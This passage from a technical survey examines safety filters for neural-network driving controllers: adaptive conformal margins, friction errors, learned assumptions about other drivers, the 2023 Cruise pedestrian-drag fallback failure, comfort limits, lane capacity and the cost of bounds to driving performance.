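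All these methods require engineers to set a limit on sensing error before the car drives. Engineers can measure how far a camera misjudges the distance to lorries it detects, but those measurements don't cover lorries it misses, and a safety margin large enough to allow for them would prevent the car from moving.

### Adjusting the margin from observed errors

A filter can also learn its margin while the car drives. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this for a filter that uses a neural network to judge safety from images. The network scores each proposed command by estimating how much clearance will remain if the car then drives as safely as it can. If the score is too low, a learned fallback takes over.

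One step later, the car has a new image and can calculate what the score should have been. The filter records how far each earlier score was too optimistic. It then sets a margin *q* that most of the recorded errors do not exceed, and passes the network's command only if the score clears the usual threshold by at least *q*. This use of past errors to set a margin is called conformal prediction. The adaptive version also changes the share of past errors that may exceed the margin, which starts at a chosen value *α*₁ and follows the rule

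*α*_(*t*+1) = *α*_*t* + *λ*(*α* − err_*t*).

Here *α* is the error rate the engineers accept, *λ* sets how quickly the filter adapts, and err_*t* is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise. Huriot and colleagues mostly used *α* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.05. With these values, each miss lowers *α*_*t* by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each accurate step raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss.

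The long-run share of misses is guaranteed to be at most *α* plus an allowance that shrinks with time. If *α*₁ is also 0.2, the share is at most 37% after 100 steps and about 22% after 1,000. The guarantee holds whatever pattern the errors follow, which is useful on an unfamiliar road, but it limits only how often the filter is wrong, not how badly. Huriot and colleagues call it a soft guarantee. They certify only that the fallback is the safest behaviour the network has learned, not that it is safe.

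The car can often recover from a miss without a collision. However, the filter has no access to the true state, so it detects misses by comparing one estimate from the network with a later one. If the network fails to recognise an obstacle in both images, the comparison may show no error. Huriot and colleagues assume that errors in the score go together with real changes in safety, and the method is reliable only to the extent that this assumption holds.

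Their first test used a simulated car that could only steer, with two obstacles and a view from above. The network had learned to judge safety with constant speed and exact steering. In three of the four conditions below, random disturbances changed the speed, the steering or both. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per run, over 16 runs of about 600 steps each. A step counts as unsafe if the learned score was below the threshold, whether or not the car hit anything.

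| Condition | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Disturbed speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Disturbed steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The car reached its goal in every run. The adaptive filter used the fallback for 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18 for the fixed threshold, so part of its advantage came from intervening more often.

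In the second, harder test, a simulated car had to find goals among fixed and movable obstacles using camera images. Over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, it spent an average of 287 steps in unsafe states without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 36 with the adaptive margin at *α* = 0.2. Here the adaptive filter used the fallback slightly less than the fixed one did, so its interventions were better targeted. Lowering *α* to 0.1 cut the unsafe steps to 20. But the car reached only about one goal per run with either filter, compared with 5.9 without one. Huriot and colleagues report a single fixed threshold for each test, so the results don't show how a stricter one would have compared.

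### A filter built for more grip than the road has

Errors in the assumed grip are harder to notice, because sensor readings from a wet road can closely resemble those from a dry one. The stopping-distance barrier from earlier shows how intervening early can make up for such an error. The barrier is *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), the distance left after a full stop. The filter uses a braking rate of *b* = 4 m/s², but on packed snow the car can brake at only 3 m/s². The car approaches a stationary vehicle at 25 m/s, and the network never brakes on its own.

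On snow, if *h* must keep at least 80% of its value at each tenth of a second, the filter starts braking at about 91 metres. It soon requires more than 3 m/s² of braking, which the tyres cannot deliver, and the car hits the vehicle at about 11 m/s. If *h* must keep 98%, the filter starts braking at about 203 metres and never needs more than about 2.3 m/s², so the car stops safely even though the assumption about its brakes is wrong. On a dry road both settings are safe, so the stricter one adds no benefit there.

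Borquez and Fisac tested the same effect on their simulated one-tenth-scale racing car. They built the filter for a friction coefficient of 1.05, then lowered the friction to 0.6 without changing the filter. The lower friction lengthens braking distances by 75% and reduces the highest possible speed in a bend by about a quarter. The network had trained on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners, and the test used three tracks with sharper corners, some to the right.

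Borquez and Fisac compared a strict filter, which required the vehicle to keep at least 92% of its clearance at each step, with a permissive one that required only 45%. A third filter varied between the two according to how familiar the scene was to the driving network. To measure familiarity, they trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the laser scans that the driving network receives. It reconstructs scans well only when they are familiar, so a large reconstruction error indicates low confidence and makes the filter stricter.

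Each method drove 60 laps at each friction level.

| Filter | Crashes, friction 1.05 | Lap time | Crashes, friction 0.6 | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Strict | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Varies with confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

On the slippery track, the permissive filter crashed in 10 laps and ran out of time in two more. The filter that varied with confidence had no crashes and was half a second faster per lap than the strict one. At normal friction it was 1.2 seconds faster than the strict filter and about level with the permissive one. (The 23.6 seconds without a filter covers only the 15 laps that the car finished.)

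Sixty laps without a crash show only that the crash rate is below about 5%, at 95% confidence. That is enough to distinguish the permissive filter from the other two, but not to tell which of those two is safer. Borquez and Fisac call the results preliminary.

They also state two conditions for the method to work. The network must be more likely to act unsafely where its confidence is low. And once the filter's assumptions fail, the network's confidence must be low wherever the filter is wrong, either because the situation is unfamiliar or because the car's unexpected motion leads it into one that is.

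The test met the second condition partly because of the tracks chosen. The confidence measure cannot detect friction. It fell at the sharp corners because their shape was new to the network, and those corners were also where the car needed the grip it lacked. On an icy road that the network had driven thousands of times, confidence would stay high, at least until the car began to slide, and the filter would be at its most permissive. A fixed strict filter would keep its margin there, though in this test it added about half a second per lap.

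Borquez and Fisac argue that a deployed system generally cannot tell when its assumptions have stopped holding. They therefore reject the idea of avoiding the problem by switching a car to the strict setting whenever it leaves its operational design domain.

### Choosing what other drivers might do

A driver who brakes harder than the filter assumed won't necessarily cause a crash, because the other worst cases rarely happen at the same time. In the earlier RSS example, two cars travel at 30 m/s with a gap of 103 metres, and the filter assumes the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Suppose it brakes at 10 m/s². If the rear car accelerates for its full one-second reaction time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the front car at about 9.5 m/s. If it holds its speed during that second and then brakes at the same rate, it stops 5 metres behind the front car.

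Engineers have to decide which behaviour is reasonably foreseeable, because neither RSS nor the IEEE standard sets the values. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (Leung, Veer and colleagues, 2022) shows that if they allow for everything physically possible, even a car travelling alongside in the next lane counts as unsafe, because its driver could swerve at any moment.

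One proposal is to learn the limits from recorded driving. It assumes that careful drivers do not enter situations where a collision is unavoidable. Each car is surrounded by an ellipse that other cars must stay out of, and a barrier function describes how quickly a driver lets the distance to this ellipse shrink. A program then finds the strictest limit on that rate that still fits most of the recorded driving. It looks for the strictest limit because a rule that allowed everything would fit the data perfectly. The method needs no recordings of crashes, which are rare and which nobody can collect on purpose.

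Leung and colleagues then add the learned rule to the reachability calculation described earlier, in which an opponent tries to cause a collision. The opponent may now do anything that leaves the car at least one response within the rule, and the car must find one. They chose this order because the reverse would have made the other driver responsible for following the rule.

One study compared four assumptions for pairs of cars on a motorway, looking two seconds ahead. The table gives the share of all the situations the study considered.

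| Assumption | Unsafe in total | Unsafe here, safe in the worst-case analysis | Safe here, unsafe in the worst-case analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other driver does the worst physically possible | 10.9% | – | – |
| Other driver keeps to the learned rule | 9.8% | 0.15% | 1.3% |
| Both cars brake fully without steering | 11.9% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Both cars keep their speed and direction | 12.2% | 2.8% | 1.5% |

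The learned rule allows about an eighth of the situations that the worst-case assumption forbids, and adds almost no needless restrictions. The last two assumptions do add needless restrictions because they also fix what the car itself does, so a situation counts as unsafe even if the car could escape by steering.

The learned assumption was still cautious on real traffic. When Leung and colleagues applied it to recordings from a Los Angeles motorway in which nobody crashed, the most critical moments came out as unsafe, almost as strongly as under the worst-case assumption. Every moment came out as safe under the assumption that both cars brake fully, which the researchers consider the most optimistic of the four.

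Leung and colleagues acknowledge that their assurances fail if another driver breaks the learned rule. The training data contain only safe interactions, so the rule does not cover drunk or sleeping drivers, and the assurances are likely to fail in the encounters where they matter most. Leung and colleagues suggest adding a separate detector for unusual events, but the car would then depend on that detector to recognise dangerous driving soon enough.

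### Deliberate interference

Attackers who interfere with a car's sensors can choose an error that ordinary testing would almost never produce. Rober and colleagues point out that such attacks can cause substantial errors in learned perception. A margin based on the errors engineers saw in normal driving may then be far too small.

Interference with a car's sensors does not change a fixed limit on its commands. If the limit keeps sideways acceleration to 3 m/s², the car cannot swerve harder than that, whatever its cameras show. But a wrong command within the limit can still take the car out of its lane in about a second.

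A safe set that depends on traffic could exclude harmful commands that a fixed limit would allow. But if the checker uses the same cameras as the driving network, one false image can cause errors in both. A checker with its own radar or lidar is less vulnerable, because the interference would have to produce matching errors in different kinds of sensor.

Guarantees about average error also give weak protection here. A miss rate of 20% over 1,000 steps allows 800 accurate steps followed by 200 misses in a row. If the controller acts ten times a second, those misses last 20 seconds.

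### When the fallback does harm

Every filter with a fallback assumes that the fallback is safe in the situation where it starts. A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, involving a driverless taxi from the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, shows what can happen when this assumption is false. Like a filter's fallback, the taxi's harmful manoeuvre was a preset response that software selected using sensor data, although it was not a filter's correction of a network's command.

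According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose how the car responded to a collision based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stop and stay where it was. Either response can be sensible, depending on the circumstances.

That night, a human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. In an analysis published by Cruise (2024), the engineering consultancy Exponent found that she landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. The car was travelling at about 30 km/h and began to brake and steer a quarter of a second before the impact. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would probably not have avoided this collision either.

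The car stopped within two seconds, with the pedestrian underneath. Just before the impact, the lidar detected little of her except a raised leg that pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. The preset response to a side impact was to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and should not have needed to move, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place. The car set off again, reached 12 km/h and dragged her about six metres. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

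The left-side camera showed her legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault that required an immediate stop. This much simpler check did not need to recognise a person, so it still worked after the perception software had failed.

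According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise's written report the next day did not mention that the car had started moving again, so outsiders at first had an incomplete account of how the fallback contributed to the injury.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles when the accident happened. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so road testing on this scale would probably have missed the fault.

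Cruise updated its collision-detection software and says that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary that night. Staying put is not always safe either, since a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Choosing the right fallback still depends on the software recognising what kind of collision has just happened.

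## What the bound costs in driving performance

Widening a filter's margins makes it safer but leaves the network fewer ways to drive. To see what this costs, let *J*(π) be the score of a driving policy π, meaning a complete rule for which command to give in each situation. Let Π be the set of all policies and Π_*U* the set of those that always stay inside the envelope. Every policy in Π_*U* is also in Π, so

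max *J* over Π_*U* ≤ max *J* over Π.

A bound cannot raise the best achievable score. It leaves that score unchanged if at least one of the best policies stays within the bound. For example, a braking limit of 4 m/s² has no effect on the best score for a trip where the best driver never brakes harder than 3 m/s². The same limit greatly lowers the score when the car is travelling at 25 m/s with a stationary vehicle 60 metres ahead, because only braking at 5.2 m/s² or harder avoids a crash.

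The inequality applies to the best possible policies, but engineers can only test the policies that training finds. A bound can help training get closer to the best, as it did in the motorway tests by De Cooman and colleagues, where networks with limits learned about four times faster. A bounded network can therefore outperform an unbounded one in a test without contradicting the inequality.

The score also has to measure what people want. Under the scoring rules that Sisask and colleagues used, a network could get its highest score by accepting up to a 6% chance of a collision to gain one waypoint. Few passengers would object to a filter that lowers the score by forbidding that risk.

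### When a filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter does not have to reduce a learning network's performance, although many researchers have assumed that it does. The proof applies to a perfect filter, the least restrictive kind described earlier, which changes only commands that could lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

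The proof uses the facts that the car follows a safe policy whatever policy the network learns behind the filter, and that any safe policy passes through the filter unchanged. The filtered network can therefore drive in exactly the ways that a safe driver can, and the best score is the same for both. If training gets within ε of the best score behind the filter, the filtered car's score is within ε of the best safe policy's. Oh and colleagues also prove that a learning method that converges on ordinary problems of this type still converges with the filter in place.

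This result is useful because engineers can build the filter once and then train any network behind it without teaching the network about safety. But it compares the filtered network with the best *safe* policy, which may score well below the best policy overall. The definition of a safe command doesn't take probability into account, so a command that leads to disaster once in a billion times is forbidden, just like one that always does. In traffic, another driver could swerve at any moment, so the best policy that excludes every possible disaster might be to stay parked.

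Engineers avoid this by limiting what other drivers are assumed to do, as RSS does. The theorem then applies only if the filter is perfect for those assumptions. In the earlier example of two cars at 30 m/s, the shortest gap from which the rear car can stay safe is 56 metres, so a filter that intervenes only at that gap is perfect. The RSS filter intervenes at 103 metres because it allows for a reaction time. If the car can in fact react at once, the RSS filter blocks safe driving at every gap between 56 and 103 metres, and the theorem doesn't rule out a loss of driving performance.

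Driving breaks the theorem's other conditions too. The theorem requires an environment whose behaviour never changes, but roads get wet and other drivers may adapt to a cautious car. It also requires every trip to start in a safe state and stay in one, but another car that cuts in too closely can remove the safe gap in a moment. Nobody can compute the perfect filter for realistic traffic, and Oh and colleagues had to approximate it with neural networks in their tests.

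Those tests used a small simulated robot car. In one task it had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall, and in the other it had to follow a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. Oh and colleagues trained networks with each of two filters. One used a learned network to classify states as safe or unsafe, and it let through some violations. The other simulated the fallback until the car had stopped, and it had no violations in five training runs on either task. With either filter, the final score matched or exceeded that of networks trained without one. On the circle task, networks trained with the simulating filter also learned faster, probably because no training time went to attempts that ended at the wall.

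These results support the claim that a filter need not hold back learning, but they don't measure how much performance is lost by driving safely. The standard unfiltered training ended an episode as soon as the car hit something, so it also strongly favored avoiding collisions. Both networks were therefore trained toward much the same policy. The bound cannot raise the best achievable score, so the filtered network's lead on the circle task means that the unfiltered network had not found its best policy.

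### Comfort limits and clipped commands

Results were less favourable in a test on recorded street scenes. Researchers from the University of Freiburg, Bosch and Coburg University limited simulated cars to motion that passengers would accept (Rothenhäusler, Jost et al., 2026, *Comfort by Construction*). They took limits on speeding up, braking, sideways acceleration, lengthwise jerk and sideways jerk from an earlier study of passengers' preferences. They used a tight version of these limits, which keeps to what seated passengers find comfortable, and a loose version, which goes up to the extremes of observed human driving.

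The limits apply to how the car moves, while the network commands an acceleration and a steering rate. The program therefore has to work out, ten times a second, which commands keep the motion within the limits. For a car with wheelbase *L*, moving at speed *v* with its front wheels turned by an angle δ, the sideways acceleration is about

*v*² tan δ / *L*.

Sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so the permitted steering shrinks quickly as the car speeds up. Steering and acceleration also depend on each other, since speeding up in a bend pushes passengers sideways with more force. The program tries 17 steering rates, calculates the permitted accelerations for each, and keeps the largest rectangle of commands that fits inside the result. Every command in this rectangle is permitted, but some permitted commands are left out.

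The network in this study picks from a grid of 91 actions, each combining one of 7 accelerations with one of 13 steering rates. The simplest way to apply the limits is to clip each chosen command to the rectangle. At high speed, clipping makes many actions identical.

Suppose the 13 steering rates run from −60 to 60 degrees per second in steps of 10. In a tenth of a second, each turns the front wheels by a whole number of degrees, from −6 to 6. Suppose also that a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase is driving straight, and its sideways jerk may not exceed 5 m/s³, the figure from the UN rules. Its sideways acceleration may then change by at most 0.5 m/s² in each tenth of a second.

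| Speed | Largest permitted steering change per step | Different steering commands after clipping | Spacing if all 13 are spread over the permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3.1° | 9 | 0.52° |
| 10 m/s | 0.77° | 3 | 0.13° |
| 20 m/s | 0.19° | 3 | 0.03° |

At 10 m/s, the clipped network can only hold the wheel still or steer as hard as the limits allow to either side, so it has to alternate between these commands to make a gentle correction. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this "grid collapse".

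Rothenhäusler and colleagues address this with an adaptive grid, which spreads the same number of actions over the permitted rectangle at every step, so all 91 remain different. The outermost actions are the limits themselves, and the middle one repeats the previous command if that is still allowed. The drawback is that the same action produces different commands at different speeds, as with the squashing layers with moving limits described earlier. The network therefore receives the edges of the rectangle and its previous command as inputs. The researchers gave the clipped network the same inputs to make the comparison fair.

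### Fewer completed trips and more collisions

Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained the networks on 80,000 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested them on 10,000 others. Each scene lasted 9.1 seconds, and the same network drove every vehicle in it. A vehicle left the scene when it reached its goal, hit something or left the road. The table gives the share of vehicles, averaged over three training runs.

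| Limits and type of control | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Loose, clipped | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Loose, adaptive grid | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Tight, clipped | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% |
| Tight, adaptive grid | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

A third design, in which the network commanded the jerk directly, reached fewer goals and had more collisions than the other two under both sets of limits.

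Under the loose limits, completed trips fell by less than two percentage points, but collisions rose to 3.4 times the rate without limits. Under the tight limits, collisions rose to 4.7 times that rate. Rothenhäusler and colleagues write that enforcing the limits "costs little", which is a fair description of the fall in completed trips under the loose limits but hard to defend for collisions.

The lost trips also had different causes. Under the loose limits, the adaptive network completed 1.85 points fewer trips than the unbounded one. Extra collisions account for 1.17 of those points and vehicles leaving the road for another 0.46, so the loose limits mainly made driving more dangerous. Under the tight limits, completed trips fell by 6 points. More than half of that loss came from vehicles that hadn't arrived when the scene ended, so tightening the limits mainly made driving slower.

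The researchers reply that the unbounded network's low collision rate is misleading, because it depends on manoeuvres that no driver would choose or passenger accept. The network exceeded even the loose limits in well over a quarter of its steps, and its jerk reached 46 times the limit and its acceleration nearly twice the limit. In the simulator, a car can go from full braking to full throttle in a tenth of a second. A real car's brakes and engine take longer to respond, so some of the collisions the network avoided in simulation would have happened on a road.

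This is a good reason not to take 0.48% as the rate a real car could achieve, but a weaker reason to accept 1.65%. Passengers who would complain about an emergency stop on an ordinary trip would want one if a lorry pulled out in front of them. A fairer comparison would limit the car only to what its tyres, brakes and steering can do. The study doesn't include a version with those limits, but the collision rate for one would probably fall between the other two. When comparing the loose and tight limits, Rothenhäusler and colleagues write that comfort restricts how well a car can react defensively. They suggest that designers who want more room can choose looser limits.

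The choice of limits mattered much more than the choice of grid. Moving from loose to tight limits raised the collision rate by about half a percentage point, while the two grids differed by at most 0.15 points. Under the tight limits, the clipped network had fewer collisions than the adaptive one. The adaptive grid's clearest advantage was in keeping vehicles on the road.

Designers could also lift the comfort limits when a collision is close. This would recover much of the lost safety in a driverless car, but it would defeat the purpose of the limits in a system like openpilot, because the fault they guard against might be a false report of an imminent collision.

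### Following distance and lane capacity

Comfort limits restrict how a car moves, while RSS restricts where it may be, and the space it needs has a cost for everyone on the road. If every car in a lane travels at speed *v* and keeps a gap *d* to the next, and each car is 5 metres long, the number of cars passing a point each hour is

3,600 *v* / (*d* + 5).

In the earlier RSS example, a car travelling at 30 m/s needed a gap of 103 metres with cautious values for reaction time and braking, and 20 metres with permissive ones. The cautious gap allows about 1,000 cars an hour and the permissive gap about 4,260. The next table adds two lower speeds and compares both gaps with the two-second headway that Kuutti and colleagues and Brosowsky and colleagues set as the target for their test controllers.

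| Speed | RSS, cautious values | RSS, permissive values | Two-second headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1,300 | 3,000 | 1,440 |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 1,170 | 3,860 | 1,600 |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 1,000 | 4,260 | 1,660 |

With the cautious values, a lane carries the most cars at about 37 km/h. Above that speed it carries fewer, because the required gap grows with the square of speed. At 108 km/h, a motorway full of such cars would carry 40% less traffic than one where everybody kept two seconds apart. With the permissive values it would carry two and a half times as much. Whether the formula reduces or increases traffic flow therefore depends on four values that no standard has fixed.

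Faster reactions alone do not bring traffic flow up to that of a two-second headway. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, gives example values with a reaction time of only 0.3 seconds but keeps the same cautious braking assumptions. At 30 m/s, these values require a gap of 70 metres, which allows about 1,440 cars an hour. Most of that gap comes from assuming that the front car may brake twice as hard as the rear one.

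Using one set of values for all conditions would be worse still. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) notes that the safe distance differs greatly between an icy hill and a dry, flat road, and argues that a single worst-case distance is unlikely to produce a car people want to use. Suppose the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s², while the front car has reached a dry patch and can brake at 8 m/s². With a one-second reaction time, the formula gives a safe distance of 487 metres at 30 m/s, and the lane carries about 220 cars an hour. To use a shorter distance on dry roads, the car has to detect that the road is dry, which can be difficult, as the previous section showed.

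### Fitting RSS to human driving

Several groups have tried to set the RSS values from how people drive. *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (2021) tests the original formula and a modified one on 6,146 car-following episodes recorded on Shanghai motorways, 223 of them safety-critical. A later Shanghai study, *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025), calls the original distance overly conservative and tries to shorten it without reducing safety.

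One change in the 2025 study concerns the maximum acceleration in the formula. A computer-driven car can detect whether it is speeding up, and if it isn't, the cautious distance falls from 103 to 86 metres without any new assumption about other drivers.

*RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) treats the choice of RSS parameter values as an optimisation problem and evaluates the result on recorded driving in Los Angeles. Its method needs few recordings of crashes or near misses. Leung and colleagues similarly learned a limit on other drivers' behaviour from safe driving.

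Fitting the values to human behaviour would keep bounded cars from slowing traffic, but it assumes that people keep a safe distance. There is some reason to doubt this in Germany, where the insurers' accident research department (UDV) began its study *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* partly because crashes caused by insufficient distance were increasing. A filter fitted to those drivers would treat their gaps as normal. It might still be safer than they are, but because a computer reacts faster and doesn't get distracted, not because it keeps a safer distance.

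Developers have not settled the matter either. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software, describes its parameter values as "only suggestions and open for discussion".

### Needless braking

A long required distance also makes a car brake when there is no danger. This probably happens most often after a cut-in, when a car from the next lane moves into the gap. *Naturalistic Driving Data for the Analysis of Car-following Models* compares a mathematical model of car-following with recorded driving and finds that the model drives more conservatively than people do, especially after cut-ins. The new gap is often much shorter than the driver behind would like, but that driver coasts until the gap has grown again rather than braking hard.

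Under RSS, the car changing lanes has the first duty to keep a cut-in safe, but a filter that checks only the following distance doesn't account for this. Suppose a car moves in 60 metres ahead while both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. With the cautious RSS values, the filter brakes at 4 m/s² for about 1.2 seconds, slowing the car by 17 km/h, after which the gap is long enough for the new speed. A driver who coasts, slowing at 0.5 m/s², reaches a sufficient gap after about seven seconds. Both responses are safe if the front car holds its speed. The filter's harder braking helps only in the unlikely event that the front car makes an emergency stop during those seven seconds.

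The filter's braking also affects the vehicle behind. If its driver is 30 metres back and takes 1.5 seconds to react, brief braking by the filter shortens the gap by about 7 metres, which is uncomfortable but harmless. If the filter instead brakes to a standstill at 4 m/s² and the driver behind then brakes equally hard, the driver needs a gap of 45 metres to stop in time and hits the car. A fallback that is safe with respect to the traffic ahead can therefore cause a crash from behind, although the human driver would usually be at fault under RSS.

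How often a filter brakes needlessly depends a lot on its design. In Xu and colleagues' tests with undertrained networks, a filter that checks a stored braking manoeuvre used full braking in 65.7 of every 1,000 steps, while their own filter used it in 3.3. At ten steps a second, that is 6.6 seconds of full braking in every 100 seconds of driving, compared with a third of a second. Neither filter allowed a collision, and nearly the same number of vehicles reached their exits with each, so most of the extra braking was avoidable.

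Performance also depends on the shape a filter uses to represent a vehicle. When Xu and colleagues replaced the exact rectangle with a slightly larger capsule, full braking doubled to 6.9 steps in 1,000. A cruder simplification can reduce performance while adding almost no safety. One filter from earlier research, which describes the lane in terms of a car's distance from its centre, let through 0.75 vehicles per second, compared with 0.87 without a filter, and still allowed 1.22 collisions per kilometre, compared with 1.39.

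With the best filters, by contrast, about 1.2 vehicles per second reached their exits, over a third more than without a filter. This is consistent with the principle at the start of this section, because vehicles driven by the undertrained networks often crashed before reaching their exits, and the filters prevented those crashes. When Xu and colleagues made the same filter more cautious, letting the safety margin shrink by at most 10% per step instead of 50%, the flow fell from 1.20 to 1.02 vehicles per second, although there were no collisions at either setting.

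### Training a network to need its filter less

If a network often outputs unsafe commands, even a well-designed filter will intervene often. Engineers can reduce this by training the network with the filter in place, but the network may then learn to rely on the filter, as the one trained with ShieldNN did. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports the same problem in a simulated navigation task, where a network trained only behind a filter did well with it and much worse without it. When training also included a reward for satisfying the barrier condition, the network reached its goal even with the filter removed.

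Xu and colleagues instead penalized the network at each step in proportion to how much the filter had changed the network's acceleration and steering rate. The penalty also counters the vanishing gradients described earlier. The team took ten undertrained networks and trained each one further on both maps. The table compares the networks before and after this extra training.

| Measure | Before | After |
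|---|---|---|
| Collisions per km, driving without the filter | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Vehicles reaching their exit per second, without the filter | 0.86 | 1.02 |
| Commands the filter changes, driving with it | 13.7% | 6.1% |
| Full braking per 1,000 steps, driving with the filter | 3.1 | 0.23 |

No vehicle crashed during this training. In the same extra training without a filter, using an ordinary reward based on time to collision, vehicles crashed 2.29 times per kilometre while learning and 0.59 times per kilometre afterwards. The network trained with the filter was safer on its own, drove more efficiently and needed less correction. This is strong evidence, at least in simulation, that much of the loss in driving performance caused by a filter comes from the mismatch between filter and network, which training can reduce.

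Networks can also learn from a barrier function without any filter, though they then have no safety guarantee. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) trained small simulated vehicles at a junction with a reward that fell whenever their commands broke a barrier condition. The score added a point for each vehicle that reached its exit, subtracted one for each collision, and deducted a little for harsh driving. The best network trained with the barrier reward scored 8.5, compared with 7.7 for the best one trained on time to collision and 4.5 for the best trained on distance. It would also have needed the least correction from a filter. Its advantage over a well-tuned time-to-collision reward is modest, but the barrier reward worked well at every setting tried, while many settings of the other two gave negative scores.

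Training can also reduce the burden that a bounded car places on other road users. In an earlier Honda project, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, 2019) let a network choose when to turn at a junction without signs and how hard to accelerate. A program predicted the other vehicles' positions and removed any choice that could lead to a collision.

The program alone could have driven the car by going as soon as it predicted no collision. Isele and colleagues objected that a single fixed behaviour suits neither busy nor quiet roads. In heavy traffic, a driver may have to take a gap with only a few metres to spare, while on a quiet road it is more considerate to wait for the one approaching car. They gave the network one point for completing the turn and deducted 0.1 points for every 0.2 seconds that another vehicle had to brake, so two seconds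 of braking cancelled the reward. They report no collisions during training. Their guarantee is weaker than that of a worst-case filter because it assumes that other drivers behave roughly as predicted.

### A roundabout with and without human drivers

Xu and colleagues also compared their filtered networks with human drivers. They took recordings of 1,264 cars and vans at a roundabout near Aachen in Germany and replaced every human driver with a network that started at the same time and place and followed the same route. The median trip took 10.3 seconds with the networks and 12.0 with human drivers, and no network-driven vehicle crashed. With the networks, 2% of vehicles stopped before entering, compared with 13.8% with human drivers.

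About 90% of the saving came from the roundabout entry. Human drivers had an even chance of entering ahead of a vehicle that would arrive in 3.9 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for the networks. The networks could use such small gaps because every vehicle broadcast its position, speed and route, which let the filter check the gap exactly. The filter also had no right-of-way rule. In one case, a network entered ahead of a vehicle already in the roundabout, forcing that vehicle to slow from 8.8 to about 3 m/s.

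The faster trips are therefore weak evidence of how much a bound would reduce driving performance on ordinary roads, where the larger gaps needed around human drivers would cancel some of the time saved. The recordings also left out periods with pedestrians or cyclists.

The saved time would come with a less comfortable ride. The typical jerk was 3.66 m/s³, almost four times that of the human drivers (0.94), because neither the training nor the filter discouraged high jerk. Adding the comfort limits that Rothenhäusler and colleagues used would make the ride smoother but would also rule out some of the hard braking that the small gaps depend on.

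## Whether bounded driving is predictable, and for whom

The filtered networks at the Aachen roundabout stayed inside their envelope and never crashed, but they often entered ahead of vehicles that human drivers would have waited for. A bound lets people rule out some motions. How useful that is depends on how many motions remain and on what the person watching the car needs to know.

### How much freedom a bound leaves

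comma.ai's 2018 limits allowed any acceleration between −3.5 and 2 m/s². Suppose two cars start side by side at the same speed, and one accelerates as hard as the limits allow while the other brakes as hard as they allow. After *t* seconds, the distance between them is

½(*a*_max − *a*_min)*t*².

After two seconds the spread is ½ × 5.5 × 4 = 11 m, more than two car lengths, and their speeds differ by 40 km/h. The starting speed does not appear in the formula, so the spread is the same in town and on a motorway until the braking car stops.

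The sideways spread is also large. With the UN limit of 3 m/s² on lateral acceleration and a steady jerk of 5 m/s³, a car on a straight road can move 4.4 m to either side in two seconds. The two extremes are 8.8 m apart, or two and a half lanes.

Narrower limits make the car's position easier to predict, but they also increase its minimum stopping distance. The first row of the table shows roughly what a powerful car's brakes and motor can deliver.

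| Permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Spread after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Shortest stop from 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 to 4 | 6 m | 24 m | 54 m | 39 m |
| −3.5 to 2 | 2.8 m | 11 m | 25 m | 89 m |
| −2 to 1 | 1.5 m | 6 m | 14 m | 156 m |
| −1 to 1 | 1 m | 4 m | 9 m | 313 m |

With the limits in the last row, people could predict where the car would be in two seconds to within a car length, but the car could not stop for a lorry 300 metres away.

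A jerk limit reduces the spread in the car's possible positions with a smaller increase in stopping distance. For a car that starts at a steady speed under openpilot's old limits, adding a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ reduces the spread from 2.8 to 1.5 m after one second and from 11 to 8 m after two. It lengthens the shortest stop from 25 m/s by about 9 m.

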